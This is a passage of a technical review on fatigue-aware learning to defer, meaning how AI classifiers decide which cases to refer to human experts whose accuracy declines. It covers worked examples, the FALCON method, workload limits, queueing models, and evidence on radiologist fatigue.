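Suppose a session has four cases, and the model has a 90%, 85%, 60% and 55% chance of being right on them. The expert is right 95% of the time on the first case they receive, 90% on the second, 80% on the third and 70% on the fourth, regardless of which cases they receive.

One possible rule defers a case whenever the expert's exact current accuracy is higher than the model's, ignoring how the referral will affect the expert's accuracy on later cases. It defers the first case because the expert is 95% accurate and the model 90%, and the second because the expert is 90% accurate and the model 85%. The expert's accuracy then falls to 80% on the third case and 70% on the fourth, but the model's is even lower, so the rule defers those too. The expected number of correct answers is 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70 = 3.35.

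If the model decides the first two cases and the expert the last two, the expected number of correct answers is 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.95 + 0.90 = 3.60. The model alone would get 2.90. The first rule gets 0.25 fewer than this split because it uses up the expert's best accuracy on cases that the model could decide almost as well.

The best plan can be found by working backwards from the last case, a method called dynamic programming. Let ρ be the number of cases referred so far, w(ρ) the expert's accuracy on the next one, and a_t the model's chance of being right on case t. V_{t+1}(ρ) is the expected number of correct answers on the cases after t if the system makes the best decisions from then on. The system should defer case t if

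w(ρ) − a_t ≥ V_{t+1}(ρ) − V_{t+1}(ρ + 1)

The left side is the gain from deferring this case, and the right side is how much the referral lowers the best expected result on later cases. Deferring the first case gains 0.05, but it tires the expert and so lowers the best expected result on the other three from 2.70 to 2.55, a loss of 0.15. The table shows the best plan through the session.

| Case | Model's chance of being right | Gain from deferring | Future cost | Best decision |
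|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.15 | Model |
| 2 | 85% | 0.10 | 0.15 | Model |
| 3 | 60% | 0.35 | 0.05 | Expert |
| 4 | 55% | 0.35 | 0 | Expert |

A referral can tire the expert and make them less accurate on later cases. No cases follow the last one, so a system should defer more readily as the session nears its end. If experts need a few cases to warm up, an early referral can instead make them more accurate on later ones.

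In this example, the system has all four cases in advance. In a real queue, it would have to average over the cases that might still arrive.

### When is it worth looking ahead?

If the model were right 85% of the time on all four cases, the simple rule would defer the first two and keep the others, for an expected 3.55 correct answers, the most any plan can achieve. Looking ahead helps in the original example because the model is least accurate on the last cases.

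Seznec, Menard and colleagues analyse a more general version of this problem in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2020). At each step, a system chooses between options whose rewards can only decline. If all the options decline only with use, or all decline only with time, always choosing the current best option gives the highest total reward. This does not hold when one option declines with use and another with time. The four-case example is mixed in this way because the expert's accuracy declines with use, while the model's declines over time as harder cases arrive.

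Deferring whenever the expert is currently more accurate than the model ignores future fatigue, and the resulting loss can grow in proportion to the length of the session. Suppose the model is right on 90% of the first 50 cases and 60% of the next 50, while the expert is right on 95% of the first 50 cases received and 70% of any others. This rule defers all 100 cases and gets an average of 82.5 right. Leaving the first 50 cases to the model and deferring the next 50 to the expert gets an average of 92.5 right.

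Seznec and colleagues proved that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the simple rule can lose at least a quarter of a point per step, even when given every current reward exactly. Any strategy that has to learn about the declines as it goes can lose at least an eighth of a point per step. Suppose one option declines with use, the other declines with time, and the first is currently better. If the first will fall below the other's current value before the session ends, the system should save it and use the other now, before its value drops. If the first will stay better to the end, saving it only loses reward. A strategy that is still learning cannot predict which will happen. These are worst cases with sudden drops, so they do not predict how much a hospital would lose, but they suggest that a system needs some advance knowledge of how the expert tires and which cases are likely to come.

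### Choosing from a whole batch

The problem is easier when all the cases are available before anyone starts. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, consider a batch in which the operator's hit rate and false alarm rate depend on how many tasks the system refers. For each possible number of referrals, they calculate how much the expected loss from errors would fall if the operator took a given task, and select that many tasks, taking those with the largest reductions. They then choose the number with the largest total reduction.

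The same procedure solves the four-case example. If the system always refers the cases that are hardest for the model, the expected number of correct answers is 2.90 with no referrals, 3.30 with one, 3.60 with two, 3.55 with three and 3.35 with four, so two referrals are best.

Kaza's team tested the method with people who classified objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or non-hostile. In the first experiment, participants received 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects in two-minute rounds, and the researchers estimated hit and false alarm rates from the 18 people who had completed at least 55% of their tasks. In the second, 14 other people worked under two referral policies. One selected how many tasks to refer and which ones. The other always referred seven tasks picked at random from a batch of 30. The first policy led to a lower average penalty for errors (p = 1.6 × 10⁻¹²).

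Both policies used the same estimates of how performance depends on workload. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of choosing the right tasks but gives little evidence of the benefit of allowing for the operator's decline. In the team's simulations, a policy that chose tasks carefully but always referred the same number did almost as well as the full method.

Workload in this experiment also meant time pressure rather than accumulated fatigue. Participants could rest between rounds, and the computer decided any unfinished tasks roughly by coin toss. Kaza and colleagues found that a simple model, in which people finish ten tasks and chance decides the rest, came within 0.1 of the measured hit and false alarm rates. Most of the decline at high workloads may therefore come from running out of time.

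### How FALCON works

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues published FALCON (Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation), which learns a deferral rule for cases that arrive one by one, as they usually do in a clinic. The system decides whether to refer each image based on a state made up of the image and the workload ρ, the number of images it has referred so far in the session. The workload rises by one if the expert decides and stays the same if the model decides.

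A curve links the workload to the expert's accuracy. Accuracy first rises while the expert warms up, then declines towards a minimum. In the form in which Mou and colleagues reuse the curve for one of their simulated experts, it is

w(ρ) = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) · (ρ / ρ̂)², if ρ ≤ ρ̂

w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − ρ̄))), if ρ > ρ̂

The expert starts at accuracy w₀ and reaches w_peak after ρ̂ cases. Accuracy then falls along an S-shaped curve towards w_base. The fall is steepest at ρ̄, and k determines how abrupt it is.

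Zhang's team drew new values of these parameters for each training session so that the system would learn to work with many different experts. Each session on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, had 200 images. Setting each parameter to the middle of its range gives the following expert.

| Images already referred | Expert's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 12 | 89% |
| 50 | 84% |
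| 75 | 68% |
| 100 | 51% |
| 150 | 45% |

The team's image classifier was right 65% of the time on CIFAR-100. The expert in the table becomes less accurate than that after about 78 referrals. If this expert labelled all 200 images, about 62% of the labels would be right. If the expert labelled 78 randomly chosen images and the classifier labelled the rest, 72% would be right. Much of the benefit can come from stopping referrals once the expert becomes less accurate than the classifier. A system gains more if it also refers the images the classifier is most likely to get wrong.

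### Limits on referrals

FALCON treats deferral as a constrained Markov decision process, in which each decision earns a reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the decision. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under the constraint, the number of referrals should stay between a lower limit, d_l, and an upper limit, d_u. The upper limit protects the expert's time, and the lower limit keeps the expert involved. Varying the limits also lets the researchers compare methods at different levels of coverage.

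To enforce the limits, training uses Lagrange multipliers, which act as adjustable penalties. If R is the expected reward and C the expected number of referrals, the system learns to maximise

R − λ_u (C − d_u) − λ_l (d_l − C)

After each round of training, the multipliers change according to

λ_u ← max(0, λ_u + α(C − d_u))

λ_l ← max(0, λ_l + α(d_l − C))

where α sets the size of the step. If the system refers too many cases, λ_u rises, which makes each referral more expensive. If it refers too few, λ_l rises and works like a subsidy. When referrals are within the limits, both multipliers shrink towards zero. If λ_u is 0.05 and λ_l is zero, a referral is worthwhile only if it adds more than 0.05 expected correct answers, after subtracting its future cost. The limits apply to the average over training sessions, so a single session can still exceed them.

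FALCON learns by trial and error on simulated sessions, using a standard reinforcement learning method called proximal policy optimisation. It also estimates the total reward still to come from each state, so its decisions account for how a referral now reduces later rewards by tiring the expert. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per image, so a correct answer 100 images later has only 37% of the weight of one now. As a result, FALCON gives too little weight to fatigue late in a long session.

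### Results on simulated experts

Zhang and colleagues plotted accuracy against coverage, from 0% (the expert decides everything) to 100% (the model does), and measured the area under the curve. The area multiplied by 100 is the average percentage accuracy across all levels of coverage. They compared FALCON with four earlier methods that do not model fatigue.

| Images | FALCON | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
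| CIFAR-100 photographs | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Colon pathology, four types of tissue | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Microscopy of mouse bone | 86.1 | 84.6 |
| Photographs sorted by emotion | 64.4 | 63.3 |

FALCON did best on all four data sets, but its lead on colon pathology was less than one point. The measure also weights every level of coverage equally, including ones that a particular service would never use.

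On CIFAR-100, the researchers also varied how quickly the expert tired. In one version, they trained all the methods on the fatigue pattern used in the test. In the other, they trained them on the usual wide range of experts and did not train them further on the test pattern.

| Expert's accuracy during the session | FALCON's lead, trained on this pattern | FALCON's lead, no specific training |
|---|---|---|
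| Stays above 80% | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Peaks after about 40 images, then declines gradually | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Falls from over 90% to under 50% within 80 images | 5.0 | 4.2 |

With specific training, FALCON's lead grew as the expert tired faster, as expected if the lead came from handling fatigue. But FALCON was also ahead when the expert hardly tired, so part of its lead probably has another source. Combining human and model did not beat the better of the two alone when the expert was steady, but it beat both over much of the range with the other two patterns.

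These results do not show how much looking ahead contributes. FALCON uses the expert's workload in its decisions, while the four methods compared with it treat the expert's accuracy as fixed. A rule that used workload to estimate the expert's current accuracy, but ignored how each referral would affect later accuracy, might achieve much of the same improvement.

In an ablation, a test that removes part of a method, Zhang's team gave an ordinary deferral method the same kind of memory as FALCON but trained it without the decision process. Adding memory made the ordinary method more accurate when it referred few cases and less accurate when it referred many. FALCON was more accurate than both versions at every level of coverage, so memory alone does not explain its results.

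The ablation changed several features at once, though. The version with memory was trained with a different loss function. It also tracked an estimated workload, based on the probability of each referral, because its training method could not handle a count that jumps by one. Its weaker results could come from either of these differences or from a failure to look ahead.

### A mammography curve without radiologists

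The expert in these tests is a formula that picks one of the wrong labels at random when it makes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues tried to make the test more realistic with a curve from mammography, in which radiologists' rate of correct recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. FALCON again beat the other methods, without further training.

This was still a simulation, and no radiologist worked with FALCON. The researchers replaced an invented curve with a measured one, but they still drew the simulated expert's answers at random. The curve's percentages set the chance that the expert labelled an image of colon tissue correctly.

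The curve comes from *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance* (Cowley and Gale, 1997), which analysed a British scheme in which radiologists test themselves on a set of films. Performance did not vary significantly with the time of day but declined after 70 or 80 minutes of reading. These radiologists read a fixed set of films, so we cannot tell from the data how they would tire if a model took some of the cases.

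Correct recalls are also only one part of accuracy. *The time course of cancer detection performance* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2011) interprets the decline in correct recalls as a stricter threshold for recall, which would also reduce false alarms, but the simulation models it as a loss of accuracy on every type of tissue. If the radiologists' ability had not changed, there might be less reason for a system that could adjust for their threshold to take cases away from them.

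### Hard cases and recovery

In FALCON's simulations, the expert's chance of a mistake depends on workload and not on the image, so an image that confuses the classifier is no harder for the expert than any other. This makes referrals look more useful than they would be if the expert and the classifier struggled with the same images. Suppose the expert in the four-case example is 15 percentage points less accurate on the last two cases because those cases are hard for people too. Deferring those two is still the best plan, but its advantage over the model alone falls from 0.70 correct answers to 0.40.

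In these models, every referral also adds the same amount to the workload. In practice, a system that keeps the easy cases sends the expert the hard ones, which may be more tiring. Mou and colleagues note that fatigue in their simulated experts doesn't depend on case difficulty, and Zhang's team plans to add such a link. If hard cases are more tiring, a count of referrals underestimates the expert's fatigue when the system is most selective.

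FALCON also assumes that the expert never recovers during a session. Under this assumption, an expert who reads 50 cases without a pause ends up as tired as one who reads 50 over a whole day. With recovery, the best plan can change. In the four-case example, suppose each case the model decides gives the expert enough rest to undo the effect of one referral. The best plan is then to defer the first, third and fourth cases, which gives 0.95 + 0.85 + 0.95 + 0.90 = 3.65 correct answers. The first referral no longer lowers the expert's accuracy on later cases, because the expert recovers while the model decides the second case. A system that assumed no recovery would leave the first case to the model and get 3.60.

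Queueing researchers have included recovery in their models for longer. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (Gupta and Srivastava, 2022) models an operator, such as an airport screener, who can inspect each item normally or with extra care, skip it, or rest. Work tends to raise a score that combines workload and fatigue, and rest lowers it. The operator is fastest at a moderate score, because boredom and strain both slow people down. Extra care earns a higher reward but takes longer and raises the score faster, so the best choice depends on both the score and the length of the queue.

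The best policy for such an operator can be simple. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019), a survey of related models, reports that the operator completes the most tasks if given a new one only while a measure of how busy they have been is below a threshold.

These models cannot directly replace FALCON's curve, because they describe how fatigue changes people's speed, not their accuracy. Gupta and Srivastava also assume that the system can observe the operator's state, for example from brain signals or eye tracking, and they chose the rates of tiring and recovery for illustration. FALCON could include recovery by lowering its workload count whenever the model decides a case, but someone would first have to measure how quickly real experts recover.

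## Can workload limits, breaks and case ordering replace a model of fatigue?

A service that has not measured how its experts tire and recover can still limit how many cases each of them gets, refer fewer cases when a backlog builds up, and schedule breaks. But these remedies rest on other assumptions, and most of the evidence for them concerns speed or fairness rather than accuracy.

### Limits on referrals

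Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, describe DeCCaF, a method that divides suspected fraud cases among a team of analysts. It handles a whole batch, such as a day's cases, at once:

1. A classifier estimates the probability of fraud in each case.
2. A second model estimates each analyst's chance of judging the case correctly. It learns from past cases, each of which needs an answer from only one analyst.
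3. A solver assigns every case to one analyst or to the classifier. It looks for the assignment with the most expected correct decisions that keeps to each analyst's capacity.

The solver uses constraint programming, which searches for the best combination of choices that satisfies fixed rules. Suppose analysts A and B can each take one case. A has a 95% chance of being right on the first case and 90% on the second, while B has 90% and 60%. If the system gives each case in turn to the best available analyst, A gets the first and B the second, for 1.55 expected correct decisions. The solver gives the first case to B and the second to A, which raises the expected total to 1.80.

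Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications with nine simulated analysts, and it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In five of six scenarios it clearly beat an earlier method that fills the analysts' quotas one case at a time, and in the sixth it did no better than random assignment. Every analyst had to take about a tenth of the cases, so the tests show the benefit of choosing who gets which case, not of limiting anyone's workload.

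Without workload limits, a system that only maximises accuracy may send every case to the best expert. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) prevents this by setting a minimum and maximum share of cases for each expert and for the model. During training, the method estimates who should take each example, then adjusts these estimates just enough to bring the average shares within the limits. The deferral rule learns from the adjusted estimates.

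One data set in the slides *Probablistic learning to defer* consists of tissue images that three pathologists had labelled. The unrestricted system sends every image to the best pathologist and is right 99.42% of the time. The table shows the results when the model had to take about a quarter of the images.

| Limits on the pathologists | Share of pathologist with 91% accuracy | With 87% | With 99% | System accuracy |
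|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 12% | 46% | 97.42% |
| Equal shares | 26% | 23% | 26% | 96.35% |

Giving each pathologist an equal share of the images lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. But this comparison assumes that the best pathologist would be just as accurate with three-quarters more work. If the extra images lowered that person's accuracy by more than about 2.3 points, equal shares would be more accurate overall.

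Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, control coverage, the share of cases the model decides without an expert. Their system can also combine the model's answer with a chosen expert's. If average coverage falls below the target during training, the system incurs a penalty proportional to the square of the shortfall, and the penalty grows as training continues. This limits total human work, but one expert could still get most of it.

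### The first and the last permitted case

A workload limit doesn't account for how much less accurate the expert may become before reaching it. In the earlier four-case example, the expert tires with each referral, and the model is least accurate on the last two cases. If the service allows two referrals and the system refers a case whenever the expert is currently more accurate than the model, it uses both on the first two cases and gets an expected 3.00 right, compared with 3.35 without a limit. If it saves both referrals for the last two cases, it gets an expected 3.60 right, the best possible result.

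A workload limit can work as well as a fatigue model if the number of cases is right and the system chooses them well. But the service would need to know how the expert tires to be sure the number is right, and the system would need to see or predict later cases to choose well.

The period a workload limit covers also matters. A limit of 80 cases a day allows all 80 to arrive within two hours, and Alves and colleagues note that balancing work over a month is not the same as balancing it daily. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a system that learns experts' abilities while assigning them tasks, under limits on their long-run workload. Such limits could still allow an exhausting day if quieter days made up for it.

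### Pressure from a growing queue

An expert who is busy nearly all the time will have a long queue, even if the expert can keep up on average. If cases arrive at random and reading times follow an exponential distribution, the average wait before reading starts is

W = s · u / (1 − u)

where s is the average reading time and u is the share of time the expert is busy. The table assumes that a case takes one minute on average.

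| Cases per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 48 | 80% | 4 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 19 minutes |

At 54 cases an hour, an expert who slows down by 5% doubles the average wait, from 9 to 18 minutes. An expert who sees the queue growing therefore has a strong reason to hurry.

Hospital staff seem to speed up under pressure. Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, analysed over 17,000 patient transports within a hospital and about 3,000 heart and chest surgery patients. Transporters worked about 3% faster when their load rose by 20%, and surgery patients went home about two days earlier when the unit's load rose by 10%. A faster transport gets the same work done, but an early discharge can mean less care, and it was associated with slightly higher mortality.

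The speed-up did not last. After a week with the load 1% above average, surgery patients stayed about six hours longer. A 10% increase in this measure of overwork was associated with a 2% increase in the risk of death. These are correlations, and busy periods may also bring sicker patients. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* also found a workload beyond which hospital staff could no longer compensate by working harder, and patients stayed longer. It estimates that using flexible staff at such times could have saved the hospitals up to $138 million over 23 months.

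The threshold policy mentioned earlier comes from *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue* (Savla and Frazzoli, 2009). It holds back new tasks from an operator who has been too busy, even if tasks are waiting. Suppose an operator needs 60 seconds per case when moderately busy and 75 when overworked. Working nonstop, the overworked operator finishes 48 cases an hour. If resting 10% of the time keeps the operator at the faster speed, the total is 54. Savla and Frazzoli proved that no other policy can handle a higher arrival rate before the queue grows without limit. According to *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component*, the result applies to tasks that all require the same amount of work.

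Gupta and Srivastava treat hurrying as a choice that software can recommend. In their model, every waiting task adds a fixed penalty per unit of time, which is a reason to work less thoroughly or skip tasks. In a triage system, the algorithm could decide the skipped cases. But a radiologist under pressure may shorten the search without telling anyone, and a deferral rule would then overestimate the radiologist's accuracy.

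### Referring fewer cases when the queue is long

In spring 2023, Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models three connected decisions: whether to keep or remove a post, whether to send it for review, and which waiting post a reviewer should see next. Platforms often use fixed thresholds for the first two, which can overload reviewers at busy times and waste their capacity at quiet ones.

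Lykouris and Weng weigh the expected harm of relying on the AI against lengthening the review queue. Suppose the expected harm is 0.3 per hour if a post is kept and 0.5 if it is removed. The AI keeps it, and the expected harm over ten hours is 3. If the designer gives this harm a weight of 2, the system sends the post for review only when fewer than six posts of the same type are waiting. Reviewers then work on the type with the most posts waiting, after adjusting for how hard each type is to review.

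*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for a language model's answers. Its system refers an answer for review when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of the review plus that of the extra delay for other queries. With the costs used in the experiments, the formulas give these thresholds for the last query of a session.

| Queries already waiting | Refer if the model's accuracy is below |
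|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 7 | 9% |

In tests on mathematical and medical questions, this method generally did much better than rules that ignored the queue, as long as the expert was slow enough for queries to build up.

In both models, human reviewers are always right, so a long queue causes delay but no extra mistakes. Referring fewer cases at busy times may still protect an expert from rushing. But queue length is a poor measure of fatigue, because an expert may have an empty queue at the end of a long shift or a full one just after a break.

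The assumption also causes a problem because the system of Saketos and colleagues estimates the model's accuracy from how often the expert agrees with it. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model is right 80% of the time, and the expert makes mistakes independently of the model. An expert who is right 90% of the time agrees with the model on 74% of queries, while a tired one who is right 80% of the time agrees on 68%. The expert's fatigue therefore makes the model look less accurate. If the system required an estimated accuracy of 69% to accept the model's answers, it would stop accepting them and start referring these queries to the tired expert.

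### Uninterrupted batches and scheduled rest

Breaks reduce time on task, but interruptions can harm concentration. One breast imaging practice used to read screening mammograms in the middle of other work, and telephone calls and procedures frequently interrupted the reading. It then set aside time to read them in uninterrupted batches.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 7,984 | 1,538 |
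| Recall rate | 20.1% | 16.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 5.6 | 7.2 |

The fall in recalls was statistically significant, but the rise in cancer detection was not. The second rate corresponds to only about 11 cancers, so the comparison cannot rule out a large loss of detection. No group continued to read with interruptions, so other changes between October 2001 and July 2003 could also explain the result. Longer unbroken sessions might themselves have reduced recalls, as in the English data.

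Evidence for scheduled rest is weaker. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* covers 8,338 emergency reports from the hospital mentioned earlier, which schedules rest before night shifts and another 48 hours after them. Senior colleagues corrected fewer reports later in the shift.

| Part of shift | Reports per hour | Reports corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Day, first three hours | 30.3 | 28.9% |
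| Day, remaining five hours | 23.6 | 22.2% |
| Night, first six hours | 30.1 | 22.9% |
| Night, last six hours | 10.3 | 19.0% |

The paper suggests that scheduled rest offsets fatigue, but no comparable group worked without it. Corrections also fell more during day shifts, even though the hospital made no special arrangements for rest before them. The time radiologists had for each report rose from two minutes to almost six late at night, which could have prevented errors even if they were tired. The reviewers may also have become tired and overlooked more mistakes.

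A service also should not assume that a short break restores an expert's accuracy, given the earlier results from baggage inspection and English breast screening.

### Should hard or urgent cases come first?

Putting hard cases first helps if fatigue reduces accuracy more on hard cases than on easy ones. With this order, an expert who reads 50 hard and 50 easy cases and becomes tired halfway through would read all the hard cases before becoming tired.

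| | Rested | Tired |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on easy cases | 98% | 96% |
| Accuracy on hard cases | 85% | 75% |

The expert gets an average of 90.5 cases right with the hard ones first and 86.5 with the easy ones first. If tiredness lowered accuracy by the same number of points on hard and easy cases, the order would make no difference. If hard cases are more tiring, starting with them could make the expert less accurate on every later case.

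Direct evidence is lacking on whether ordering cases by difficulty or urgency improves accuracy. The English reading-order trial did not sort cases by difficulty, and the Singapore study of urgent X-rays did not measure accuracy. Shorter waits are a good reason to put urgent cases first, whether or not doing so improves accuracy.

### Simple rules or a fatigue model?

| Approach | Data needed | Ease of explaining it to experts | Main risk if its assumptions are wrong |
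|---|---|---|---|
| Referral limit | Each expert's usual accuracy and a suitable maximum | Easy | The limit wastes a steady expert's ability or lets a tired one continue |
| Queue-aware rule | Arrival rates, reading times and the cost of delay | Moderate, because the threshold keeps changing | A tired expert with a short queue gets too many cases |
| Breaks and ordering | Little for breaks, estimates of difficulty for ordering | Easy | Breaks take up working time without improving accuracy |
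| Fatigue-aware rule | Accuracy at different workloads and speed of recovery | Hard, especially if the rule is a neural network | The system takes cases away from an expert who is not tired |

The four-case example shows how much a wrong assumption about fatigue can reduce accuracy. The fatigue-aware plan refers the two cases hardest for the model, while a looser limit allows three. The table gives the expected number of correct answers if the expert tires as described and if the expert stays 95% accurate throughout.

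| Rule | Expert tires | Expert does not tire |
|---|---|---|
| Refer whenever the expert seems better | 3.35 | 3.80 |
| Refer the three hardest cases | 3.55 | 3.75 |
| Follow the fatigue-aware plan | 3.60 | 3.65 |

The limit of three is within 0.05 of the best choice in both situations, though it is the best in neither. The fatigue-aware plan loses 0.15 if the expert does not tire, and the rule without a limit loses 0.25 if the expert does tire. Other numbers could change the ranking, but a loose limit is a reasonable choice when a service does not know whether its experts tire.

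A service could also switch between rules. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, change the deferral policy when the system becomes uncertain because the data have changed. Their two methods outperformed existing ones in fraud detection. A hospital could similarly follow a fatigue model while it predicts planted-case results well, and return to a fixed limit when it does not. The hospital would need enough planted cases to detect when the predictions get worse.

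## Do the fatigue curves used in deferral research match measured human performance?

Whether a service needs a fatigue-aware rule depends on how much its experts' accuracy falls. In the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published with FALCON, simulated experts can lose 20 to 70 percentage points of accuracy within a session. Most clinical studies find much smaller changes, and some find that accuracy improves.

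### How the simulated experts tire

For each session, the benchmark draws the expert's peak and minimum accuracy at random from a range.

| Images | Peak accuracy | Minimum accuracy | Images per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 80–100% | 40–50% | 200 |
| Photographs sorted by emotion | 80–100% | 30–40% | 100 |
| Colon pathology | 90–100% | 60–70% | 100 |
| Microscopy of mouse bone | 90–100% | 60–70% | 100 |

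In a session of 100 images, the expert's accuracy peaks after about 3 to 10 referrals and falls fastest after 25 to 50. With the middle value of every range, a pathology expert is right 89% of the time after 20 referrals, 73% after 50 and 67% after 75.

The two halves of the curve do not meet. With the same middle values, accuracy drops from 95% to 92% when the formula for the decline starts to apply. If the peak comes late and the decline is early and gradual, accuracy can drop by about ten percentage points from one case to the next.

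The curve's shape also has little psychological support. For the warm-up, Zhang's team cites Newell and Rosenbloom's work on the law of practice, in which people improve quickly at first and then more slowly, but the benchmark's experts do the reverse. For the S-shaped decline, the team cites a paper by Steven Estes on subjective mental workload, which is how loaded people feel, not how many mistakes they make. It also cites psychometric curves from Gyles and colleagues, which are S-shaped but plot detection against signal strength, not time.

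### The mammography curve

The benchmark's only clinical curve comes from Cowley and Gale's study, in which correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 films. The data came from PERFORMS, a British self-assessment scheme that began in 1991 and logs the time of every answer. Neither Zhang's team nor later accounts of the study by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues give the number of readers, so it is unclear how precise the two percentages are. Taylor-Phillips's team describes the rise in misses and the fall in false alarms as a trend, but the statistical analysis showed only that performance varied during the session.

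Gale explains in *PERFORMS* that the scheme judges "correct recall" by comparing each recall decision with the opinion of other radiologists, and counts detected cancers separately. The cases are difficult, and far more of them are malignant than in ordinary screening, so Gale advises caution in applying the results to real screening.

The pace is also slower, with participants typically taking 120 to 150 minutes to read and review 60 cases. At that rate, they would get through roughly 30 to 40 cases in the 70 or 80 minutes before performance declined, about half as many as an English screening expert reads in that time. FALCON counts only cases, so it would treat a slow reader and a fast one as equally tired after the same number. Gale also describes participants reading the 120 cases as two sets of 60, about six months apart. If the scheme already worked that way when Cowley and Gale collected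 their data, the 100 films could not all have come from one sitting.

The largest problem is that the simulation applies a 12-point fall in correct recalls to the expert's overall accuracy. About a third of the cases in Cowley and Gale's set were malignant. If a third of them merited recall, a 12-point fall in correct recalls would lower overall accuracy by only four points, and a six-point rise in correct decisions on the other cases would cancel that loss.

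### Size, speed and shape

The table shows radiologists' reading-test results as accuracy on a set in which half the cases are positive, so that they can be compared with the simulated experts. For the two bone X-ray tests, whose AUCs appear in the review by Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, the conversion also assumes normal distributions of equal width and a neutral criterion.

| Expert and task | Period | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
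|---|---|---|
| Simulated, CIFAR-100 | Up to 200 referrals | −30 to −60 |
| Simulated, pathology | Up to 100 referrals | −20 to −40 |
| Radiologists, bone X-rays | Before and after a workday | About −3 |
| Radiologists, bone X-rays | Day shift and after a night shift | About −12 |
| Radiologists, chest CT test | 100 scans | About −19 |

Only the decline in the chest CT test is close to the benchmark's in both size and speed, and the test's design may have exaggerated it. The decline after a night shift is also large, but it followed a night of work rather than two hours of reading.

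In routine screening, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that English experts' overall accuracy rose during a session, whereas the benchmark assumes a decline. The experts' recall rate did fall, but it fell fastest at the start, while the benchmark's decline begins slowly. Zhang and colleagues themselves note that performance on simple repetitive tasks often declines exponentially, which is also fastest at first.

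Some evidence supports a warm-up followed by a decline. In the reading tests that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reanalysed, hits rose in the shortest sessions and fell in the longest. The researchers suggest that readers may at first get better at finding abnormalities, then level off and decline, while specificity keeps rising. But this pattern combines different people and tasks. The annotators in the records Mou and colleagues used had sharp drops and recoveries that no single S-shaped curve would fit.

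### Why the size of the decline matters

A small error in the expert's estimated accuracy costs very little, because it changes the decision only on cases where the expert and the model are almost equally good. Suppose the expert's true accuracy is w, but a fixed rule assumes w + δ. The rule defers every case on which the model's chance of being right, a, is below w + δ. It is wrong to do so when a lies between w and w + δ, and each of those cases costs a − w in expected accuracy. If f is the density of a near the threshold, the total loss is

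∫ (a − w) f da, from a = w to a = w + δ, which equals fδ²/2

Underestimating the expert by δ costs the same. With f = 2, each one-point band of model confidence contains 2% of the cases.

| Error in the expert's estimated accuracy (δ) | Cases that go to the wrong decision-maker | Average loss on those cases | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4% | 1 point | 0.04 points |
| 5 points | 10% | 2.5 points | 0.25 points |
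| 12 points | 24% | 6 points | 1.44 points |
| 20 points | 40% | 10 points | 4 points |

An error ten times as large causes a hundred times the loss, so a benchmark that exaggerates the decline in human performance exaggerates the benefit of adapting to it by much more.

The loss over a whole session is smaller than the table may suggest, because a rule trained on data from the whole session is fitted to the expert's average accuracy. If accuracy falls steadily by D during the session, the average loss is fD²/24. With f = 2, the loss is 0.12 points for a 12-point fall and 1.7 points for a 45-point fall, which is typical of the benchmark's CIFAR-100 experts. The loss also depends on the shape of the curve, and a sudden fall halfway through causes three times the loss of a steady fall of the same size.

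The benchmark's results are consistent with the direction of this calculation. When all methods trained on the pattern used in the test, FALCON's lead over the best rival grew as the expert tired faster. Three patterns are too few to test whether the benefit grows with the square of the decline.

The formula has several limits:

- It assumes that referrals do not cause the decline. It would therefore put the loss at zero for a rule that knows the expert's exact current accuracy but tires the expert too early.
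- It counts all errors equally, so it understates the harm when a reader becomes stricter and misses more cancers.
- It assumes that the model's confidence is accurate and spread fairly evenly near the threshold. If the model is 85% confident on every case, overestimating an expert who is right 80% of the time can cost five points, not 0.25.
- It assumes that the system can refer as many cases as it likes. If a service fixes the number of referrals, misjudging the expert by the same amount all day need not change which cases the expert gets.

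### Recovery during breaks

To isolate the effect of referrals, Zhang and colleagues let their simulated experts recover overnight but not during a session. Real working days include breaks. In *How much is enough?*, Scott and Gale surveyed 451 British film readers. The most common session length was 60 to 89 minutes, and the most common break lasted up to ten minutes.

Models of recovery already exist. Zhang's team cites work by Jaber and colleagues, who used exponential functions for cycles of fatigue and recovery. In a simple model of this kind, fatigue F runs from 0 (fresh) to 1 (as tired as possible):

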